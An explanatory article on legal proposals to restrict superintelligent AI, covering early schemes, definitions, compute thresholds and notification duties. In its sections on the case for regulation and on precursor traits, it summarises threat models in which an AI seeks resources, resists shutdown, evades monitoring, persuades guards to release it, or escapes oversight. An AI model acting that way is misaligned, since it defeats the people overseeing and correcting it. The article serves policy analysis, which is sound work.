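# Restricting the deployment of superintelligent AI through government notification, investigation and new laws

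## What the proposals ask for and where they came from

Proposals to restrict the deployment of superintelligent AI would require developers to tell a government what they are building and when they intend to use it. Officials could investigate unreported work, and the law would limit where such systems may run or ban them. The idea predates OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it now concerns most. In 2004 Richard Posner, an American federal judge, proposed a board with power to forbid dangerous research. By 2015 academics and at least one prominent technology investor had sketched versions specifically for AI.

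Superintelligence means an AI system that clearly outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the worry about it in 1965, as Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) recall in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) define it as AI that achieves or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they aim to build it. Most early authors wrote about AGI and took superintelligence to be included. The vocabulary has never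 settled, and the literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists a dozen terms for advanced AI. This is inconvenient for scholars and a more serious problem for anyone drafting a statute.

### From plan to update

Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether for the public, for selected customers or inside the company that made it. Use inside the company, before or without a public release, is called internal deployment. It matters to regulators because a model can do a lot of work, and possibly serious damage, without anyone outside the company knowing it exists.

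A model's life has roughly six stages. In planning, the developer decides how large the model will be, gathers data and reserves computer chips. There is nothing to test yet, but the developer can already estimate how much computation the training will take. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. In training, which takes weeks or months, large numbers of chips adjust the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. Developers save copies along the way, so some testing can start before training ends. In the testing stage, developers measure what the finished model can do and how it behaves when somebody tries to misuse it.

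The developer's employees often start using the model around this point to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The developer then releases it in one of two ways. It may keep the model on its own machines and sell access, which it can later withdraw. Or it may publish the parameters, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and the developer cannot recall it. Updates continue after release, and further training, new tools or a connection to other software can give the model abilities that it lacked when the developer tested it.

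The early proposals differ mainly in the stage of a model's development at which the government would intervene. A government that steps in at the planning stage must judge a system that does not exist yet, while one that hears of a model only at release has missed the four earlier stages.

### The argument for acting beforehand

The case for intervening before deployment rests on a series of linked premises, the first of which is that AI could advance rapidly. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's ideas, describe three ways this might happen. Cheap hardware might already be available when the right software is developed, so that its owners could run thousands or millions of copies at once. Machines might design faster chips, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. Or a system might improve its own software and use the gain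 to find further improvements. Any of these could produce what they call a hard takeoff, in which an AI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less.

The warning signs could be faint, because progress might look manageable until quite late. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare the automation of AI development to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI development still needs half the human effort it once did, automation has at most doubled its pace, but if it needs only one per cent, the pace could be up to a hundred times the original.

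Another concern is loss of control, which does not require a hostile machine. Extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. It is also hard to specify exactly the right goal. Yampolskiy and Fox argue that threatening punishment, the usual remedy for dangerous agents, would fail because an AI far more powerful than humans could evade monitoring and would need nothing that people could offer in exchange for good behaviour. They recommend sealed hardware only as a stopgap, because a system cleverer than its guards may persuade one of them to let it out.

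They conclude from this that if humanity hands power to machines that do not do exactly what people want, "we will not be able to take power back." The legal argument depends most on this premise. Other technologies have killed people and then improved because somebody survived to investigate the accident and rewrite the rules, but with superintelligent AI there may be no second attempt. The same survey also describes a slower way to lose power, in which people hand over one decision after another to useful systems until replacing those systems is no longer practical.

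Liability law is poorly suited to such a harm. It acts after an injury, when a victim sues and the manufacturer pays, and the prospect of paying makes other manufacturers careful. This requires a functioning court and a defendant with enough money. *Risky Business*, Rosen's (2004) review of Posner's book, reports that Posner valued the extinction of the human race at $600 trillion, a figure he called arbitrary. No company is worth more than a small fraction of that. A developer can lose only what it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to guard against losses many times larger. Liability can still be useful for smaller harms.

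The conclusion is that someone must know about a dangerous system and be able to stop it before it is in use. Competition is part of the reason to give a government that role, even though developers know their own systems far better. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller, who expected each developer to reason that if it did not take a given risk, somebody else would take it first. A company that held back alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. A rule that binds every competitor removes that excuse, at least within one country.

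Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. Among those whom Sotala and Yampolskiy review, Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that one could improve indefinitely, Blay Whitby saw no particular motive for machines to act against people, and Alfred Nordmann thought ethical concern was too scarce to devote to unlikely futures. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that ignoring the risk requires real confidence in at least one of four claims: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major danger, that very little useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. They compare the risk to that of asteroids, which scientists study even though the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next hundred years is probably below 0.1 per cent. This is a good reply to people who want to do nothing, but a weaker defence of prohibition,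 because tracking an asteroid costs little and doesn't stop anyone from doing their work.

### Three early schemes

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) dealt with disasters in general, from asteroids to bioterrorism. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he took modest comfort in the fact that the danger would be greater in several decades, which left time to prepare. "But we must begin," he added, and he said the work could not be left to scientists alone. His main proposal was a federal catastrophic risk assessment board. Scientists planning a project in a dangerous area would have to submit it for review, and the board would forbid it if it found an undue risk to human survival.

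AI was on Posner's list, though not near the top. In *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a page of extracts from the book on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Posner expects robots of more than human intelligence, perhaps within decades, and suggests that slowing technology down may be the right response to scientific accidents of this type. Yet he thought that dedicated efforts on AI could wait while people gathered information. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) counts superintelligent machines among the threats that Posner set aside because they needed decades of further science. The first board of this kind was therefore a general one whose scope included AI.

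The weak point was the phrase "undue risk". Posner wanted to define it through cost-benefit analysis, but his numbers are inconsistent. He valued the whole human species at $600 trillion, yet Parson reports that he assigned $700 trillion to a biological attack killing 100 million Americans. A board that could choose its numbers so freely could justify nearly any ruling. Rosen thought the problem went deeper, because people disagree about which risks are worth taking and only politics can settle such disagreements. He called the proposals impractical and thought few of them had a realistic chance of being adopted in America.

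Parson was more sympathetic, but he distinguished between two kinds of risky research. A government can easily halt dangerous experiments in particle physics, because they need huge, expensive machines that the public pays for. It can hardly control the knowledge behind biological weapons, which is cheap, widely dispersed and bound up with useful medicine. AI resembles both cases. Training one of the largest models takes enough hardware to be noticeable, but a model whose parameters are public spreads as easily as any other file. Parson wrote that he was "deeply skeptical about who to trust" with decisions to restrict scientific and civil liberties in response to bioterrorism.

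Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Fox, an associate of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), designed their boards for AI from the start. They modeled them on the institutional review boards that have overseen medical and social research at American universities since the 1970s, and on the 1975 Asilomar guidelines, in which biologists restricted some recombinant DNA experiments and banned others. On the proposed boards, a team of AI experts trained in ethics would review each research proposal and put it in one of two classes. Narrow work, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, would go ahead. Work that might lead to full AGI would face supervision, funding limits, or a partial or complete ban. Safety research would be encouraged as long as its risks were proportionate to its benefits.

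This places the review at the planning stage, because Yampolskiy and Fox did not believe that anyone could constrain a superintelligent machine by rules. The rules therefore had to bind the researchers, and early. This approach depends on sorting proposals correctly before the work has begun, but a language model planned as a writing aid and one planned as a step towards AGI might look identical on paper. Yampolskiy and Fox also concede that university boards have limited formal power of enforcement, and a company that pays for its own research has no grant that could be withdrawn.

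The third scheme came from the technology industry. Sam Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015) called on the United States and all other governments to regulate "superhuman machine intelligence". Altman was then president of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Altman wanted rules to stop people misusing machine intelligence, for instance to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, and to guard against a system behaving unpredictably although nobody meant harm.

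He asked first for a framework to observe progress. Governments would look around the world for groups that seemed to be training such a system or getting significant help from one. They would also watch the companies known to be working on it, which would not have to disclose their methods but would periodically show regulators what their systems could currently do. This was a shrewd distinction because it separates the facts a regulator needs from the secrets a company most wants to keep. But companies can choose which abilities to demonstrate, and a demonstration may reveal little about how the system will act elsewhere.

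Altman also suggested that beyond "a certain checkpoint", the law could require development to happen only on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any outside network. It could require a human to approve each round of change in software that improves itself, and outside reviewers to read certain parts of the code. He was not very optimistic that these safeguards would work except against accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link.

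His remaining requests were more speculative. He wanted the first superhuman system to operate under rules forbidding it to harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect other such systems under development without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to build any of this. He also wanted generous research funding for groups that complied and, eventually, a framework for humans and such machines to live together. He thought a new agency would have to run the scheme because the American government had lost the technology industry's trust. He cited SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, as a precedent for state control of private knowledge, since the government had classified it although a private company developed it.

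Altman expected a well-funded group, probably with some American involvement, to build superintelligence before a lone inventor in a garage could, and he reasoned that such a group would likely obey the rules because venture investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. To the objection that regulation would only move the work abroad, he answered that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to cancel American companies' lead in talent. That answer is fair for light regulation, such as demonstrations and code reviews, but it does not extend to a rule as heavy as confining all advanced development to isolated computers.

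Altman's post already included most elements of the later proposals: reporting by known developers, a search for unknown ones, and limits on where a system may run. He did not propose that developers obtain permission before releasing a model. He also did not say what the checkpoint would measure, how often companies would report, or what the penalty would be for not reporting. He conceded that nothing in the proposal was specific enough and offered it as the start of a conversation.

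### Funding or openness instead

The law professor John McGinnis took the risk seriously but, in Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, argued that government should not try to regulate AGI development at all and should instead fund research projects intended to make AGI safe. Funding requires no inspectors or definition of a forbidden system, and it gives researchers little reason to hide their work. But it does nothing to stop a reckless developer. Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that making some AGIs safe is not enough, because a workable plan must ensure that most of them, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. McGinnis's policy would meet that test only if a safe design arrived first and everyone else then adopted it. Altman proposed both regulation and funding, with the money reserved for those who complied with the rules.

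Ben Goertzel, who had designed an AGI architecture, argued with Joel Pitt for open-source development instead of regulation. They saw no clear line between narrow AI and AGI that a law could use, and they thought governments were unlikely to restrain such a profitable technology because of speculative long-term risks. Changing that might take an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI plain to the public, and by then there might be little time left to negotiate. They also saw a case for pressing on early, while primitive tools and hardware would keep progress slow. Their point about definitions still holds. But if superintelligent AI is as dangerous as people in this debate fear, openness has a serious defect, because publishing a dangerous system is the one form of deployment that no authority can reverse. Bill Hibbard also favoured open-source development but did not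 see it as a substitute for regulation.

Even those who favoured rules worried about enforcement. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger later considered an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and concluded that an effective version for AI would amount to a world government built for that one purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy worried that rules may achieve little if developers keep to the letter of the law but privately think the danger is overblown, so ministers are not the only people who need persuading.

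They still favoured regulation, because states have brought many other technologies under international rules and an arms race in AGI seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. They called themselves "generally supportive of regulation, though the most effective regulatory approach remains unclear." Their support is not quite independent, since Yampolskiy also co-wrote the review-board proposal. The survey ranks regulation among the promising measures only for the medium term. For the long term, they looked to AI that learns human values or has a human-like design, which makes regulation a way of gaining time.

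Lawmakers who want to restrict the deployment of superintelligent AI have to settle the parts of a scheme roughly in order. They must first define which systems the rules cover, because nobody has duties under the rules until then. Next they must decide what developers report at each stage, how outsiders check the reports, and how investigators find undeclared training. With that information, a government can decide whether a release needs its approval, where an approved system may run and what it may access, and when to order a shutdown or ban such systems altogether, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. All of these powers need agencies, penalties and courts to enforce them. Finally, states need to agree on rules with each other, because a system built in one country could do harm in every other. Wilson had proposed a treaty for this before Altman wrote his post.

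## Deciding which systems the rules cover

Legislators have three main ways to specify which AI systems a law covers. They can define superintelligence and apply the law to any system that fits the definition. They can list precursor capabilities, abilities such as evading shutdown that the law treats as warning signs of superintelligence. Or they can set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The choice affects how early a government can act. A compute threshold can apply while a system is still being planned, but a precursor list can apply only once there is a model to test. A system may not fit a definition of superintelligence until it is too late to do much about it.

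### Describing superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their definition of what it would ban had changed within the previous three weeks. Early that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published by Sanders's office, described systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release issued with the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

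These are the sponsors' summaries, and a court would apply the text of the bill. Still, the changes are substantial, since a system that equals human performance without surpassing it fits the earlier wording but not the later one. A "broad range" of domains might also be far fewer than "most" of them.

Neither summary specifies which human to compare the machine with. It could be an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, and the gap between the first and the last is enormous. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026) records that Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the House of Lords he preferred a scale devised at Google DeepMind. The lowest of its five levels corresponds to an unskilled person. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) defines the middle three as performing at least as well as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled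 adults, and the fifth as outperforming everyone. A statute that named a percentile would make the human side of the comparison much clearer.

A law would still have to say which tasks count. The DeepMind scale rates narrow and general systems separately, but Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought no law could draw that distinction. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, and nobody proposes to ban them. A language model that also writes software, proves theorems and drafts contracts is broader, but no particular number of subjects makes a system general. The count also depends on how the people who write the list divide up subjects. A model that excels at mathematics has covered one domain if mathematics is listed as one, but may be much closer to covering "most domains" if it is listed as twenty.

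The first developer prosecuted under a superintelligence ban would have no earlier cases to consult on what the ban's vague terms mean. Drafters can answer that courts handle vague words such as "reasonable" all the time, but courts do so with the help of many earlier cases.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, shows how difficult the judgement could be. OpenAI released it on the day Sanders announced his bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which people can solve every environment, it scored 62.7 per cent with the ARC Prize Foundation's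 standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

Under a definition that includes systems someone can "easily" modify, the higher score probably counts, because new supporting software is much easier to add than new training. A prosecutor could use those results and Brockman's remark to make a reasonable case that Astra meets the early September wording. The case under the later wording would be weak, because excellent scores on a few tests do not establish superiority across most domains. Benchmark problems are well specified and have answers that a program can check, unlike most of the thinking people do for a living.

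Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a new federal department would enforce the ban with advice from scientists, and a judge and jury would make the final decision in a criminal case. But the developer would first have to judge whether the ban covers a planned system, and would have to do so before training, when there are no test scores to use as evidence.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The bill defines the systems it covers by the damage they can do rather than by comparison with human intelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it covers systems that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. ControlAI's draft,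 *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

Astra's mathematical ability would be irrelevant under this definition. A system with mediocre general abilities might qualify if it were very good at breaking into military networks, while one that excels at science but has no means of resisting the authorities would not. This definition fits the fear behind the bill, which is loss of control, better than any comparison of test scores does, but it is harder to prove that a system meets it. No laboratory can test a model against real police, so the evidence would have to come from simulations and from inferences about what the model might do outside them. The American bill's clause on disempowering humanity has the same difficulty.

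Sobel has also backed a separate amendment that defines superintelligence differently. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines it as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must be able to do all three to qualify. A system that could paralyse the British police without disturbing any other country would therefore be superintelligent under Sobel's bill but perhaps not under the amendment.

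An earlier American bill combines the two approaches. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* paraphrases the bill as defining a superintelligent system as one that can work for long stretches without supervision, is at least as good as people at most kinds of thinking, and may be able to alter itself to escape human control. Requiring all three conditions makes the definition narrower than requiring any one of them. It would leave out a system that excelled at every kind of thinking but stopped after each answer to wait for instructions.

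### Lists of warning signs

A list of precursor traits lets a law cover systems that do not yet meet any of these definitions. S. 5493, the Senate version of the Sanders-Casar bill, lists six "precursor" traits and applies that label to anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A system with even one of these traits would be illegal, even if its developer used it only internally. The first trait is the ability to automate "or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

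Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that current models already qualify. Its strongest evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the article points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

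The objection is strong, but it depends on what "the process" means. If automating any part of AI research is enough, the bill covers software that engineers have used for years to search for better model settings. If it means the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model, then the METR estimate does not show that any system qualifies, because people could still be directing the faster work. The drafters could settle this by specifying how much of the work a system must do without a person's help, and for how long. They may also be content with the broad reading. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told journalists the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. But according to Reason, the bill uses that phrase only once and does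 not define it.

ControlAI's British draft divides its precursors into three groups. "Resources" are measurable inputs, and the minister must include compute among them, but the draft gives no figure in FLOP. "Skills" are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence, and the minister must specify four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. "Accelerants" are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build, and must include automated AI research. The minister could add to all three groups, but would need Parliament's approval for new skills and accelerants.

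The draft addresses human involvement in more detail than the American bill. A system has a skill only if it can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where a person's role is nominal or where the person only carries out the system's instructions. For automated research, the system must determine or materially influence the goals, designs or methods of the work, without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. If an AI proposes every experiment in a laboratory and a tired engineer clicks "approve" fifty times a day, the system might fall outside the British definition. It would probably still fall under the American one, which depends only on what the system is capable of doing.

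The two bills also differ on what a developer may do with a system that already has a listed ability. S. 5493 would prohibit the system. The British draft mainly targets activities designed to produce a "material" improvement in a skill. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful on the available evidence. Regulations could name tests and scores as evidence of a material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence. This lets the rule keep up with better testing, but it also means that two honest experts could disagree about whether a crime had occurred.

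Some of the listed abilities are hard to separate from ordinary usefulness. A model that finds security flaws so that engineers can repair them can also find them for an attacker. An automated trading program that earns enough to rent more servers arguably has the financial skill listed in the draft, although it is clearly not a superintelligence. Because training for one purpose can improve performance at another, the draft would require the minister to regulate abilities likely to transfer in this way. A company that wanted only a better programming assistant could therefore materially improve its model's cyberattack skill. If regulators took a strict view, a rule about warning signs would also limit how capable general-purpose models could become.

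### Counting computation

A compute threshold avoids arguments about intelligence. For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations in training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Active parameters are those the model uses to process each token, and in many recent designs they are a small fraction of the total. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but a developer can still use it to tell which side of a legal threshold a planned model will fall on, unless the model is close to the threshold.

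Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 49 billion × 20 trillion), which is below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same model would reach that threshold at about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 FLOP at about 340 trillion.

Two training-compute thresholds matter most in current law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold from January 2027. Hawley's bill would also use it, according to a summary on Congress Docket. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers models that the American laws don't. Neither threshold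 marks the start of superintelligence, and GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably already above the European one.

The totals also depend on which activities the law counts. Much of the recent improvement in AI models has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. California's law expressly counts it. The European Act's recitals count activities intended to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so they seem to cover reinforcement learning too.

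Whether the rules cover a model can depend on which operations count as training. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. Suppose that the 49-billion-parameter model, after its ordinary training on 20 trillion tokens, generates and learns from another 10.5 trillion tokens of attempts. This adds about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 10^25. A developer who counted the learning but not the generation would report about 9.0 × 10^24 and stay under the line. A law that says only "training compute" leaves room for a developer to argue that generation doesn't count.

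Neither the European nor the Californian threshold includes computation at the time of use, which is a bigger gap. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best. If the example model used a million tokens on one problem, it would perform about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the European threshold. The developer can repeat this for every important problem without changing the model's legal status, so a threshold based only on training gives developers some reason to move spending from training to use.

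Adding up the computation from all use would be a poor solution. The same model would have used nearly 10^25 FLOP by the time it had produced 100 trillion tokens for its customers, so a harmless chatbot would exceed the threshold just by being popular. A limit on the computation available for a single task would be closer to the real concern, but a single task is hard to define when a system can divide its work among thousands of copies.

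### How a threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls to a tenth in log 10 divided by log r years. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold.

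| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a tenth is enough | FLOP needed after three years, starting from 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 times | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of ability, gave estimates that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Six times a year is a reasonable fast case for legislators to plan for.

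In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the improvement that earlier work had implied. Much of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. A single yearly rate may therefore exaggerate how quickly a small laboratory can reproduce a large one's results, and lawmakers should not use the table to predict when that will happen.

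As training budgets grow, the same threshold becomes too broad. GPT-4 was one of the first models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 (*Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*). A fixed threshold can cover dozens of models that are no longer a concern and still miss a newer, more efficient model that is.

The erosion of compute thresholds does less damage to a ban on superintelligence than to rules about familiar dangers. The first superintelligent system will probably come from a developer with an enormous training budget, far above any threshold now in law. The thresholds fail later, when other developers can match that system with a tenth of the computation. Someone who thinks one new idea could produce superintelligence on modest hardware should trust the thresholds much less, and adjusting them every year would not help.

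### Moving the line, or regulating the company

The obvious fix is to update the threshold regularly. The European Commission can amend its threshold as technology develops. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would have to enact them. Hawley's bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. If approval took two years and efficiency tripled each year, the old threshold would be nine times too high by then.

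Officials would also have to decide whether to lower or raise the threshold. To keep covering the same capabilities, they would have to lower it from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year of threefold efficiency gains and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Eventually the rule would cover universities and small companies. If officials wanted to cover only the few largest developers, they would have to raise the threshold as budgets grew and accept that capabilities once considered dangerous would become exempt. A law that calls for "updating" the threshold annually but doesn't specify its purpose leaves this choice to whoever conducts the review.

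Another fix is to use computation as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for this because computation is easy to measure early but only a rough guide to risk. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and tests of their abilities would determine which further rules applied. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its abilities or reach.

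Whether a law joins its conditions with "and" or "or" matters as much as the conditions themselves. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would initially have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost over $100 million to train. As chips became cheaper, a training run of the same size could have fallen below the cost threshold and no longer been covered. Joining the conditions with "or" would have kept it covered, but would also have brought in more developers. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, a problem that can be addressed by testing capabilities but not by raising the thresholds.

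A third approach regulates companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering developers based on traits such as how much they spend on AI research. A company that is already covered can't avoid the rules by keeping a model just below a threshold or by shifting computation from training to use. The rules also cover its internal models. California partly follows this approach by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

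Revenue is a questionable test of which companies to regulate, because the company that most needs watching may not be selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product on the market. Research spending would be a better test, although it would still miss a small group that modified an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Regulating the company works well for reporting and testing duties, since officials can ask a large developer about everything it is building. A ban must also identify the forbidden system, which requires a definition of superintelligence or a list of its warning signs.

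## Reporting each stage of development to the government

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell a government body that a specified event has happened or is planned. Drafters must choose the recipient, contents and deadline of the notice and, most importantly, the event that triggers it. American state law concentrates on the public release of a model and accidents that hurt people. European law can apply earlier in a model's development, but no law in force requires developers to report the start of every large training run.

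A hypothetical example shows the gaps more clearly. An American company with $2 billion in annual revenue and offices in San Francisco and New York decides on 4 January 2027 to train a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sell it in America and Europe. Training starts on 1 March and takes 100 days. Testing lasts until the end of June, the company's engineers start using the model on 5 July, and customers get it on 20 September. The EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act all apply.

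### Planning and training

The United States briefly had a federal rule that covered the planning stage. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These companies had to tell the government about planned and current training, who held the model's parameters and how the parameters were protected. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

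The order left the timetable to the Commerce Department, which proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. A company would notify the department if it had done any covered work in the quarter or planned to within six months. The notice would be due on the 15th of the month after the quarter ended. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

Under that timetable, the company would probably have first reported a 4 January decision in the notice due on 15 April, six weeks after training began. The detailed answers might have arrived in mid-May, when three quarters of the training was done. If the company had decided a week earlier, in December, its first notice would have been due on 15 January. Quarterly reports are easy to administer, but they can be very late for an activity that lasts 100 days.

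President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized its proposal. Federal officials now see models before release only through voluntary arrangements.

The EU requires notice sooner. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model has passed 10^25 FLOP or once "it becomes known" that it will. The company in the example has known since 4 January how large its model will be, which suggests a deadline of 18 January, six weeks before training starts. According to the Act's recitals, developers can tell before training ends that a model will qualify, which supports this earlier date. If the two weeks ran from when the model passed the threshold, the notice would be due on 18 March, because the model uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes 10^25 on its fourth day of training.

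The European Commission may well learn of a model before it exists. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. Article 52 of the EU AI Act does not require the developer to say when training will start, where the chips are or what it hopes the model will be able to do. The Act also applies to models that companies place on the European market, and it generally exempts research and development before that point. A company that planned to keep a model for its own use could therefore argue that it did not have to notify the Commission. This exemption matters for superintelligence because a developer whose model can do the work of a whole research laboratory may prefer not to sell it.

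California's law applies from the first day of training, but it does not require a developer to tell the state that training has begun. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model meant to use more than 10^26 operations. Because the example company's revenue exceeds $500 million, it is also a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

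New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, according to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that registration would begin in November, and the state has since opened a portal. Companies must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

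The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. A private company must list everyone who owns five per cent or more. The Act does not require a list of models or training runs. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. A company that registers for the first time reveals that it has reached the frontier, but it could then start several more runs before its next renewal without filing anything.

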